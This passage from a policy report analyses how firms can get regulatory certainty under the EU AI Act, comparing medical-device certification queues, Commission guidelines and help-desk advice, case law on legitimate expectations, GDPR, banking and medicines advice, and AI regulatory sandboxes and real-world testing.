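| End of year | MDR applications | MDR certificates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 | 1,481 |
| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 | 3,774 |
| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 7,176 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 9,666 |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 11,252 |
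| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 12,025 |

The last column overstates the queue somewhat, because it includes applications that manufacturers withdrew or notified bodies refused. But the queue was still growing in 2025, when members issued about 4,300 certificates and received about 5,000 applications.

Most manufacturers wait more than a year. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of Commission data from August 2025, reports that 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months on average to assess a quality system together with a product, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. Notified bodies accounted for 42% of the time, and the file was with the manufacturer for the remaining 58%.

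Refusals are rare and often have little to do with safety. By February 2025 notified bodies had refused 650 of 28,489 applications, or about 2%, according to GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. IPN gives the main reasons as incomplete applications (39%) and products outside the notified body's field (26%). The checks may still have helped by leading manufacturers to fix faults during the review or not to apply with weak products. But the reasons for refusal suggest that clearer instructions on what to submit, and to whom, would have saved some time.

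The EU responded to the queues by postponing the deadlines. Devices with certificates under the old directives originally had until May 2024 to switch. In 2023 legislators extended this to the end of 2027 for the riskier classes and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided manufacturers applied in time. The extension kept useful devices in hospitals but left products on the market for years without the stricter assessment the reform was meant to impose.

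Manufacturers withdrew some products anyway. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission found that more than half of the medical device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many treatments patients lost, because a manufacturer may have dropped an outdated product with good substitutes or a device for a rare disease with none. The surveys measure delays much better than injuries avoided, and the long transition makes it even harder to tell whether the MDR has made patients safer.

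The Commission proposed loosening the regime in December 2025. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the association of German testing companies, warned that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members have a commercial interest because they sell such audits, but the breast implant case gives the warning some weight. The European Parliament's health committee has since kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

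The Commission also wants to take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk regime and assess their AI under the MDR alone. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, told Medical Device Network that this could simplify the process but that the transition would be disorderly. He thought getting notified bodies designated for AI was a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of them. He also said that a responsible manufacturer with a quality system was probably already doing most of what the AI Act requires.

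### What a similar queue would mean for AI

If notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to assess biometric systems, a provider that wanted a certificate by 2 December 2027 would have had to sign its contract between June and early November 2026. A manufacturer can accept that wait for an implant whose design stays the same for years. But a software company might replace its underlying model before the assessment was finished, and would then need a further assessment.

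Outside assessment is easiest to justify when a product changes slowly and its failure could do serious harm that money cannot repair. Recruitment software can keep people from getting jobs, but it changes quickly, and the Commission would be extending the requirement to a large market before knowing how many notified bodies could do the work. The Commission could instead start with the narrow group of biometric systems, publish waiting times and reasons for refusal, and use this information to decide whether to extend the requirement under Article 43(6).

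## Guidelines and individual advice from regulators

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products, so no notified body will tell them whether they have read the law correctly. They can instead consult official guidelines or ask a regulator, which costs little and can be done before a firm hires developers. But regulators rarely promise to keep to their advice, and the office that gives it may not be the one that enforces the law.

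### What the Commission has published

By early December 2026 the Commission had issued guidelines on five questions that help a firm work out which duties apply to it:

| Subject | Published | What a firm can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | Whether the Act bans a use |
| Definition of an AI system | February 2025 | Whether its software counts as AI |
| General-purpose AI models | July 2025 | Whether a model is general-purpose, and who its provider is |
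| High-risk classification | May 2026, draft only | Whether a system is high-risk |
| Transparency | July 2026 | When people must be told about AI |

Guidelines help most when they replace a general phrase with an example or a number. The Act bans emotion recognition at work, but a call centre might not know whether this covers its customers. Under the guidelines on prohibited practices, it may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but tracking customers' emotions falls outside the ban. In its 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission also explains that software that infers emotions from typing rhythm uses biometric data, while software that judges an article's tone from its words does not.

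The guidelines on general-purpose models set numerical thresholds. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴. A firm that plans to adapt that model to legal documents using 10²² operations can calculate before it starts that it will use only a hundredth of the limit.

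A firm can use the guidelines on the definition of AI to check whether the Act applies at all. Basic data processing that follows fixed instructions, such as sorting a table by date, is not AI under these guidelines. The recruitment-software firm can't rely on this exclusion for its whole product if the product uses machine learning to extract information from CVs.

These five documents help establish which rules apply, but they do not set a figure for "appropriate" accuracy. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the AI Office planned to develop further guidelines in 2026, including some on the high-risk requirements themselves.

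### High-risk classification: still a draft

The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. A week before that deadline, Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, stressed that the guidance needed to provide legal certainty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, fifteen weeks late. It first asked for comments by 23 June, then extended the period by a month.

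The guidelines on high-risk AI were not yet final in early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission intended to adopt them by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026) had found no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the rules apply. Even if the Commission meets its target, providers of recruitment software will have the final guidelines for only about eleven months before their duties begin.

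The draft also needs updating. In the general part, the European Commission mentions the new dates for the high-risk rules but still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems and the deadline for regulatory sandboxes, both of which the July amendment moved.

To qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), a system must meet one of four conditions; it is not enough for the provider to argue that the system is harmless. The Commission proposes to interpret these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* pointed out to employers that adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify. How people use the output matters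 only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

### Borderline cases in the draft

One of the most useful examples for recruitment is software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already listed the tasks and qualifications, and the software only turns the list into text, the European Commission would treat this as a narrow procedural task and exempt it. If the software decides which qualifications the job requires, it is high-risk. The distinction is sensible because requiring a degree can exclude more applicants than any later ranking. Developers can also see from it which feature to leave out to qualify for the exemption.

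A system that places an advertisement for nurses on a nursing website, where any visitor can see it, is not high-risk because it chooses only the page on which the advertisement appears. If a system uses people's age or professional background to decide who sees a job advertisement, it is high-risk. Some people will never learn that the job exists, so they cannot complain about being excluded.

In a third pair of examples, whether a tool is high-risk depends on who controls it. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is outside the high-risk category if the jobseeker starts it and only the jobseeker sees the results, but software that an employment agency uses to suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. Both could run on the same model and make the same mistakes, such as steering women towards lower-paid jobs. The Commission's distinction is easy to apply and follows the wording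 of Annex III, which concerns recruitment and selection, but it gives less protection to jobseekers who rely on their own software.

The draft also has new evidence on the recruitment-software firm's hardest question, whether it may put complete applications first. The Commission lists "prioritising certain applications" among the ways a system can influence hiring enough to count as evaluating candidates, which makes the feature look more like a high-risk one. By contrast, the exempt system given as an example flags incomplete forms in order to send them back to the applicant for completion.

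The firm could therefore redesign the software to ask applicants for missing certificates instead of moving incomplete files to the bottom of the list. The employer would still get complete files, and the design would be much closer to an example that the Commission considers exempt. Even unfinished guidelines can be useful in this way, because a firm can often design around a doubtful point for less money than it would take to resolve it.

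General-purpose tools are harder to keep out of the high-risk category. The European Commission proposes that a product count as high-risk if its manual and advertising present it as suitable for a wide range of tasks without consistently excluding the high-risk ones, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises an office assistant for "any task" would have to exclude ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and other listed uses in all its materials, or meet the high-risk requirements. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a court might find that the Commission goes too far in treating uses as intended because the provider didn't exclude them.

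The Commission's examples cover many common products, but a provider with an unusual one still has to reason by analogy. For lending, the Commission explains that sole traders are natural persons and that scoring their credit is normally a high-risk use. It then gives the example of a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data, and concludes that this system does not evaluate a natural person. A freelance designer's business account may show little except the designer's own income, and a lender can't tell from the example whether that is still business data.

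### Asking the Service Desk or a national authority

A firm that cannot find its product among the examples can ask the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission opened in October 2025. Its experts work closely with the AI Office. The desk's website has a form for questions and a Compliance Checker that helps firms identify their duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains in its guide *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation* that a firm can write in any official EU language and receives the reply by email.

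The recruitment-software firm could describe its sorting feature and ask whether the exemption applies. Even a cautious reply might show which part of the guidelines officials consider relevant, but the firm could not treat it as a decision. The European Commission's *Legal notice* for the website describes the information there as general, not intended for the circumstances of any particular firm, and not legal advice. The Commission also accepts no liability for errors. The notice does not mention emailed replies, but a firm would struggle to argue that a help-desk email has more authority than the official pages.

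The European Commission's published answers can leave practical questions open. In its list of frequent questions, the Commission explains that AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, come under the existing definitions of AI systems and models, though it calls its thinking on agents preliminary. A developer learns from this that agents are not exempt, but not how to test one that chooses its own steps. Answers can also go out of date. In April 2026 the list still gave February as the publication date for the high-risk guidelines.

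National authorities may also give guidance and advice under Article 70(8) of the Act, particularly to small firms and start-ups. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) states in its recitals that support for small firms should extend to small mid-caps where appropriate. An authority must take account of guidance from the Commission and the AI Board, and may have to consult other regulators if the product also falls under another EU law.

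Under this article an authority "may" advise, so a firm has no right to an answer and the authority has no deadline. The article also leaves open whether the authority must later follow its own advice. Still, a software company that licenses a language model from another company should generally prefer advice from its national authority, which will probably inspect the product. For a developer that builds the same product on its own model, the Service Desk is closer to the enforcer.

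### How far a firm can rely on advice

The European Commission acknowledges in its draft guidelines that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. If the Court ruled that sorting complete files first is a high-risk use, an exemption in the guidelines would not change that. A national court can ask the Court of Justice for a ruling in a dispute between an employer and a rejected applicant, even if every regulator agrees with the employer.

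Guidelines limit the authority that issues them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a heating-pipe cartel, the Court held that the Commission restricts its own discretion when it publishes rules of conduct and announces that it will apply them. If it then departs from them without good reason, it may violate equal treatment or legitimate expectations, the principle that protects people who relied on an authority's assurances. The companies still lost on the main point, which was whether the Commission could apply new, stricter fining guidelines to a cartel that began before it adopted them. The Court held that firms must expect enforcement policy to change.

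This protection works best for matters on which the authority has discretion, such as the size of a fine. The Commission cannot settle a question of law, such as whether a ranking tool "materially influences" a decision, by promising to interpret the Act in a certain way. A firm that followed the guidelines would therefore have a stronger case against a fine than against an order to make its product comply.

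A firm can claim a legitimate expectation from individual advice only if an authorised source gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. The Court applied this test in *Kahla Thüringen Porzellan* (2010), a dispute over state aid. If a regulator began its reply with "in general" and advised the firm to consult a lawyer, the reply would not meet the test. Draft guidelines would not meet it either, since the Commission has announced that it may change them.

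Three other judgments show what can go wrong when one authority gives the advice and another enforces the law:

- In *Expedia* (2012), the Court held that a Commission notice on minor competition cases did not bind national authorities. The French authority could therefore act against an agreement below the market-share threshold in the notice.
- *Krücken* (1988) concerned a German customs authority. The Court ruled that a national authority that misapplies a precise provision of EU law cannot create a legitimate expectation that it will go on doing so.
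- In *Schenker* (2013), freight companies had relied on a law firm's advice and on a decision by an Austrian court. The Court of Justice held that neither protected them from a fine for breaking EU competition law.

None of these cases concerned the AI Act. Its vague duties may leave more room for reliance on official advice than the precise customs rule in *Krücken*, because it is harder to show that an authority gave wrong advice about "appropriate" accuracy than about a fixed date. But *Expedia* suggests that, of the two makers of recruitment tools, the developer supervised by the AI Office could invoke the Commission's guidelines against the Commission itself, while the company that licenses its model would face a national authority that the guidelines do not bind.

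National authorities will probably follow the guidelines, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* predicts. A firm can also cite official advice as evidence that it was not negligent. The greater risk for a careful firm is probably having to redesign its product after the official view changes, since even a lenient authority can order changes to it.

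### Data protection: opinions and prior consultation

EU data protection law has a longer record of official guidance than the AI Act, and regulators have less freedom to depart from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of national regulators that later accepted the legal ground Meta wanted to use for AI training, publishes guidelines on the GDPR and gives opinions when a regulator asks. If a regulator does not follow an opinion, another regulator or the Commission may refer the matter to the EDPB for a binding decision, a power the AI Board does not have.

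Ireland's Data Protection Commission requested the board's opinion on AI models in September 2024, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December. A general answer to a difficult question thus took a little over three months. The opinion dealt with three issues:

- **Anonymous models.** A developer that trained a model on personal data may treat it as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out again is insignificant. The developer must consider both direct extraction and ordinary queries, and the means that people are reasonably likely to use.
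- **Legitimate interests.** A firm that relies on this ground must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh the interest against the effects on people. What those people could reasonably expect is part of the assessment.
- **Unlawful training.** If a developer trained a model unlawfully, this may also affect the firms that use it. A firm that deploys another company's model should make an appropriate check of how the developer obtained the data.

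The opinion describes a method for developers to follow but sets no numerical limit. Suppose testers recover a real person's telephone number in 3 of 10,000 attempts. The developer must assess this result and document its safeguards, but it can't tell from the opinion whether 3 in 10,000 is insignificant. A regulator may also look at how sensitive the data is and how much effort the testers needed. A fixed limit would be easier to apply, but the same limit could be far too lax for medical records and too strict for the names of politicians.

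Courts can later reject a regulator's reading. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines that treated pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name, as personal data even when someone else holds the key. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that such data is not always personal data for every recipient. Firms that had followed the stricter reading were safe, but some had probably taken on duties the law did not require.

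The GDPR and the AI Act often apply to the same product. Mondaq reported that the European Data Protection Board and the European Commission were due to issue joint guidelines on the overlap in 2026. These could keep a firm that makes recruitment software from getting different answers about training data from the privacy regulator and the AI authority.

The GDPR also requires firms to consult the regulator before starting some projects. Article 36 applies if a firm's data protection impact assessment, the document Google had not supplied for Bard, shows that the risk would remain high despite the firm's safeguards. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can add six more for a complex case. These periods pause while it waits for information. It can also use its other powers, including a ban.

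Regulators and lawyers generally describe prior consultation as rare, although the EU publishes no regular count. A firm has to consult only if it judges that a high risk remains despite its safeguards, and consulting delays the project and gives the regulator a reason to stop it. Firms will therefore tend to add another safeguard and conclude that the risk is now acceptable. This may be what the law is meant to achieve, but it also means that regulators, like the US tax authority with its rulings, seldom see the doubtful cases in which their advice would be most useful.

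The British government, which inherited the same rule, proposed in 2021 to make prior consultation voluntary and to let the regulator count it in a firm's favour in any later investigation. This would have removed the penalty for not consulting, so a firm with a very risky plan would have had even less reason to come forward, despite the small reward for doing so.

Another weakness of Article 36 is that the firm must disclose its plans but may get no decision to rely on. If the regulator does not reply within the time limit, the firm may begin, but it has no approval and the regulator can still investigate.

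### Banking: thousands of published answers

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps keep bank supervision consistent across the EU, has publicly answered individual questions about banking law since 2013. Anyone can submit a question through its online tool, though a bank should first consider asking its own supervisor. The EBA answers questions about how to apply the rules and passes those that require an interpretation of EU law to the Commission. Other banks can then use the published answers.

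The EBA numbers the questions consecutively, and by 2025 the numbers had passed 7,000. That total greatly overstates how many answers banks received, because the EBA rejects many questions, for example when existing rules already answer them. Each published entry gives the dates of the question and the answer, which are often a year or more apart, especially when several authorities have to agree on the wording or the Commission has to interpret the law.

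That delay is acceptable for a bank asking how to report a type of loan it will still offer in ten years, but too long for a software company that updates its product every month. The archive may still help later firms. If the EBA takes fourteen months to answer one bank, that bank may have to decide without help, but forty others that later face the same question can find the answer in minutes. The AI Act Service Desk could get much of this benefit by publishing its individual replies with the firms' names removed, instead of only a short list of frequent questions.

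The answers are not binding, but supervisors use them and banks depart from them at their own risk. Advice can therefore become new rules without going through the usual procedure. The Court of Justice considered a similar problem with the EBA's guidelines in *Fédération bancaire française* (2021). It held that a bank association cannot ask the EU courts directly to annul guidelines, because they are not binding. But the association can challenge them in a national court, which may ask the Court of Justice whether they are valid. Litigation therefore gives banks some protection against guidelines that go beyond the law.

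### Medicines: advice from the later assessor

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives far more specific advice. A company developing a medicine can submit its planned trials and ask, for example, whether 300 patients are enough or whether a blood test is an acceptable measure of success. The agency's experts normally answer within 40 days, or 70 if they need to meet the company. The advice comes from the same scientific committee that will later assess the application for approval.

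The answer binds neither side. The company may run a different trial if it can justify the choice, and the committee may change its view when new evidence appears. The committee also judges only the plan, so a company that follows the advice will still fail if the medicine does not work. Many companies still use the service, because a trial with the wrong design can waste years and tens of millions of euros.

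Two studies by people working with the agency examined how this advice related to later approvals. Regnstrom, Koenig and colleagues (2010) looked at 188 applications decided between 2004 and 2007, of which 137 (73%) succeeded. Companies that had asked for advice did no better overall than those that had not, but companies that followed the advice succeeded much more often than those that ignored it. Hofer and colleagues (2015) found a similar gap for applications from 2008 to 2012. More than eight in ten succeeded when the company's plans were in line with the advice, and about four in ten when they were not.

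Companies chose whether to follow the advice, and those that did may have had better medicines or more money, so following it may not be what doubled the chance of approval. Regnstrom and colleagues found that large companies succeeded more often than small ones. A company with a promising medicine can raise funds for the larger trial that the agency recommends, while a company that is running out of cash may have to go ahead with a small one.

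This effect is easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies all receive advice that makes no difference. Sixty have strong medicines, with a 90% chance of approval, and forty have weak ones, with a 30% chance. Fifty of the companies with strong medicines and ten of those with weak ones follow the advice.

| | Strong medicines approved | Weak medicines approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
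| Followed the advice | 45 of 50 | 3 of 10 | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Did not follow it | 9 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The gap is almost as large as in the later study, even though the advice in this example is useless. The first study contains a hint that something like this happened. If companies that asked for advice did no better on average than the rest, and those that followed it did better, then those that asked and ignored it must have done worse than companies that never asked. Either their projects were weak to begin with, or the committee was harder on applicants who had rejected its advice.

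Selection probably does not explain the whole gap, since a trial that measures the wrong outcome can prevent a good medicine from being approved. A link can also be expected simply because the committee tells companies what evidence it wants and later checks whether they have supplied it. High approval rates among companies that followed the advice may therefore show that the committee is consistent, which is what a company wants to know in advance, without showing that patients get better medicines.

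A better study would compare companies with similar medicines and budgets and record what each had planned before it received the advice. AI authorities could collect such data from the start by recording the original design, the advice and the final product for each firm that consults them. Researchers could then at least see whether advice changed what firms built, and check whether the changed systems made fewer errors.

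## How an AI regulatory sandbox works

In an AI regulatory sandbox, an authority follows a firm's work as the firm develops, trains or tests a system before launch, in addition to advising on a written plan as the European Medicines Agency does. Firms join voluntarily. The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as amended, requires every member state to have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. A state can meet this requirement by joining an existing sandbox that serves its own firms equally well.

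A participant in an AI Act sandbox gets guidance, a written record of what it did and limited protection from fines. Financial regulators, who popularised sandboxes, often temporarily exempt participants from licensing or another legal requirement, but the AI Act does not.

### Getting a place

The Act leaves the details of admission to an implementing regulation, a set of binding rules that the Commission adopts to put a law into practice. Under the December draft of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), any provider can apply, alone or with a customer, if its system is not yet on the market or is due for a substantial modification. The recruitment-software firm could therefore apply with its ranking feature while still selling the existing product.

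The authority would choose among sandbox applications by considering whether a specific legal or practical problem makes the sandbox necessary, what others could learn from the case, and how far the project serves the public. It would also consider how innovative the system is and whether the proposal is mature and economically viable. The application would be weak if the firm only asked whether ranking applicants is high-risk, because the Commission has already answered that in its draft guidelines. Asking what error rate is "appropriate" for foreign certificates would make a stronger application, since nobody has settled this and other developers face the same problem.

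The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, dated 6 March 2026, object to the test of economic viability. The EDPS pointed out that the Act contains no such test and that authorities may find it impossible to apply. It asked for objective criteria if the Commission keeps the test. The test could also favour start-ups that already have investors, although those without investors have the most trouble paying for legal advice elsewhere.

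Authorities must answer an application within three months, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. Small firms pay nothing unless their project causes exceptional costs. Under the draft, small firms also get priority, and an authority may charge larger companies in proportion to its costs. A firm whose application is rejected could appeal under national law.

### From the sandbox plan to the exit report

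The firm and the authority next agree on a sandbox plan. According to the European Commission's draft, the plan states the objectives, the end date, the legal requirements that the project covers, and the safeguards against harm. The authority will assess only the requirements in the plan, so if these cover just training data and accuracy, it won't assess the system's cybersecurity.

During the project, the authority gives guidance on what the law requires and helps identify risks, but it keeps all its normal powers. For example, if tests show that the software wrongly flags 20% of foreign certificates, the authority can advise the firm to collect more examples and retrain the model. If the error rate stays at 20% and no other safeguard works, the authority can suspend the tests or end the firm's participation.

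At the end, the firm receives an exit report describing the activities, the results and the lessons. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The draft gives the authority two months to deliver the report, which must explain the main legal issues and how the participants resolved them. Under Article 57(7), market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take both documents "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

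The recruitment-software firm assesses the ranking feature itself, so it has no outside assessment to speed up. It can use the exit report as evidence in its own file and show it to an inspector later. The inspector has to give the report some weight, but the Act does not specify how much.

Under the European Commission's draft, completing a sandbox does not create a presumption of conformity or count as approval to sell the system. A firm that follows the standard on quality management therefore has a stronger legal position on that subject than a sandbox participant has on any subject.

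A firm also reveals information by taking part. The exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree, but the draft would let the authority publish key findings that are not confidential. It would treat information as open to disclosure unless the plan marks it as confidential. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify how these provisions fit together. If a market surveillance authority later investigates the product, the sandbox authority must answer its requests for further information.

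A firm with poor early test results might therefore stay out of the sandbox, just as US taxpayers avoid requesting a ruling when it would draw attention to a doubtful transaction. The deterrent should be weaker for a sandbox, because inspectors can demand a high-risk system's technical documentation whether or not the firm joins. But if the firm stays out, an inspector might never look at the product or might not know which tests to ask about.

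Timing may be a bigger problem. Suppose the firm's country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the firm applies at once:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Application | 2 August 2027 |
| Decision after three months | 2 November 2027 |
| Plan agreed after another month | 2 December 2027 |
| End of a six-month project | 2 June 2028 |
| Exit report after two months | 2 August 2028 |

The project would begin on the day the high-risk duties start to apply to recruitment software, and the exit report would arrive eight months later. Only countries that open their sandboxes well before the deadline can help firms prepare before those duties apply.

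### What the protection from fines covers

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A firm that hides test results or ignores advice loses this protection. The protection covers only administrative fines, so an authority can still order changes or stop a test.

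It is unclear how much this is worth, because most duties for high-risk systems begin when a provider puts the system on the market, and a sandbox project normally ends before that. During the project, the firm may have few rules it could break, mainly the bans on certain practices and the conditions for tests on real people.

The protection would be far more valuable if it continued after launch. Suppose the authority advises the firm that a 7% error rate is acceptable as long as employers are warned, and the firm launches the product on those terms. Two years later, an authority in another country decides that 7% is too high. The firm could argue that Article 57(12) sets no end date and that one aim of sandboxes is legal certainty. The other authority could reply that the same paragraph deals with experiments in the sandbox and makes protection depend on the terms of participation, which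 no longer apply.

The second argument seems stronger, and a careful firm should assume that its protection ends when it leaves the sandbox. The firm could still cite the exit report as evidence of good faith, and the authority might reduce the fine or not impose one. The Commission could settle the question in the implementing regulation, but its draft contains no rule on fines.

Participants also remain liable for damage to other people. If the software wrongly moves a qualified applicant to the bottom of a real employer's list, the applicant may be able to claim compensation even though the authority approved the test. Some legal scholars fear that this liability will discourage developers from taking part, but exempting developers would leave applicants uncompensated for harm caused by the test. Insurance would cover the developer's risk while preserving the applicant's claim.

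### Data protection and other laws

The GDPR applies as soon as a developer handles personal data, even in a laboratory, so a sandbox participant can break it long before launch. Article 57(12) of the AI Act extends the protection from fines to other laws if the authority responsible for that law was "actively involved" in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. The data protection authority must take part whenever a project uses personal data. But if the authority only attends the opening meeting, the firm has a weak claim to protection under the GDPR. The firm should have the authority's role written into the sandbox plan and keep a written record of its advice.

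Lawyers have also questioned whether the AI Act can restrict fines under the GDPR. Under Article 2(7), in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment, the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two exceptions that do not concern fines. One could answer that Article 57(12) is more specific, and that legislators would not have mentioned other EU laws without meaning to include the most relevant one. The conflict may rarely arise in practice, because a regulator that helped design a test is unlikely to want to fine the firm for following its advice. The regulator can still order the firm to delete data, and the people affected can still claim compensation.

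Article 59, one of the two exceptions, lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. It covers only systems that serve a substantial public interest in fields such as health, the environment, energy, transport and public services. Participants may use the data only if they need it to meet the requirements for high-risk systems and anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. They must keep it in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. A hospital developing a tool to detect disease from old scans might qualify, but a company that sells recruitment software to private employers would not.

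The recruitment-software firm therefore needs an ordinary legal ground under the GDPR to test its system on old applications. The EDPS asked the Commission to state this in the implementing regulation, and to require each sandbox plan to list the categories of personal data and the safeguards. The other exception, a new Article 4a, could help the firm find and correct bias. It lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose under strict conditions. A firm can use Article 4a whether or not it joins a sandbox.

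### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

Under Article 60, a provider may also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. The article originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III, but the 2026 amendment extended it to AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. These tests do not count as putting the system on the market, so the provider does not have to complete a conformity assessment first.

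The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. Under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. If a country's law does not recognise approval by silence, the provider must wait for an authorisation. A provider that wants to test in two countries could therefore start in one after 30 days and still be waiting in the other.

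Approval covers the test but does not mean the product complies. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more by notifying the authority and explaining why. Providers must register most tests in an EU database. People affected by the test must normally give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output.

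That last condition is difficult to meet in recruitment. Once an employer has filled a job using the software's ranking, the employer can't easily give it to a better applicant whom the software ranked last. The recruitment-software firm could avoid the problem by asking recruiters to decide without seeing the ranking, then comparing their choices with it. This would protect applicants and show where the software disagrees with experienced recruiters, but it wouldn't show whether recruiters rely too much on the ranking when they can see it.

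Asking for consent can also make the results less reliable. Suppose 100 applicants hold foreign certificates, but only 40 agree to take part. If the software wrongly flags eight of them, the measured error rate is 20%, but the true rate probably lies between about 8% and 32%, a wider range than if all 100 had taken part. If the people who refused had more unusual certificates, even that range could be too optimistic.

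The choice between the two procedures depends mainly on whether the firm wants advice or speed:

| | Sandbox | Test under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to an answer | Up to three months | 30 days where silence counts as approval |
| Duration | Set in the plan | Six months, plus up to six more |
| Guidance from the authority | Yes | No duty to give any |
| Protection from fines | Yes, on conditions | None |
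| Document at the end | Exit report | None from the authority |
| Liability for damage | Yes | Yes |

A firm can test on real people inside a sandbox. Most conditions of Article 60 still apply, but the authority can allow a longer test.

Cars, aircraft and some other products have their own safety regimes, and the high-risk chapter of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The amendment added Article 60a, which lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in these products. A country that does must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it and require the provider to agree a testing plan with the authority. Article 60a incorporates most of the conditions of Article 60 but omits automatic approval when the authority does not respond, and the requirement that outputs be reversible. Omitting reversibility makes sense for vehicles, since braking by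 an automated car cannot be undone.

### Unfinished rules and late sandboxes

The European Commission invited comments on its draft implementing regulation until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*, and consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor in February. In April, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reported that the Commission had not yet adopted the final text. Member states therefore had to design their procedures and recruit staff without it.

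In July the Digital Omnibus on AI added a requirement that the regulation set detailed rules on governance, including how data protection authorities supervise projects and how national and EU bodies cooperate. The December draft covers these subjects only briefly, so it would need additions. It also still gives the old deadline of August 2026.

Marcelin also gives a count of national sandboxes by stage from August 2025:

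| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| In operation | 1 (Spain) |
| Setting up a sandbox | 5 |
| Intention announced | 4 |
| No plans communicated | 16 |

The figures add up to 26, so one country is missing. By May 2026, when negotiators agreed to postpone the deadline by a year, there was still only one sandbox in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Some lists also include Denmark, whose sandbox for AI projects deals largely with data protection.

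Some of the other countries were running practice exercises. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a simulation that the regulator ran with the state of Hesse and the federal data protection commissioner from May 2025. They worked through two medical uses of AI and published a final report in March 2026, along with a document explaining the high-risk requirements for medical devices that use AI. An EU-funded project called EUSAiR offered pilots for up to 90 uses between October 2025 and June 2026. These exercises can train officials and help firms find problems, but a simulation does not provide the legal benefits of Article 57.

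### A sandbox run by the AI Office

The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises. The Commission originally planned to start in 2028, but the final law sets no date and does not require the Office to open a sandbox.

In the EU-level sandbox, a provider that the AI Office supervises would get advice from the same body that enforces the law. A national authority's exit report is less useful to such a provider, because the AI Office makes the decisions after launch. The law gives priority to small firms and small mid-caps, but few of them develop both a general-purpose model and the product built on it. A start-up that licenses another company's model will normally have to use a national sandbox.

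Article 58 requires the implementing regulation to give participation in a sandbox the same legal effects throughout the EU. This clause mentions sandboxes run by member states or by the EDPS, which may open one for EU institutions, but the amendment did not add the AI Office's sandbox. A court could probably fill the gap, but the Commission could do so more quickly in the implementing regulation.

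### The Council's recommendation of December 2026

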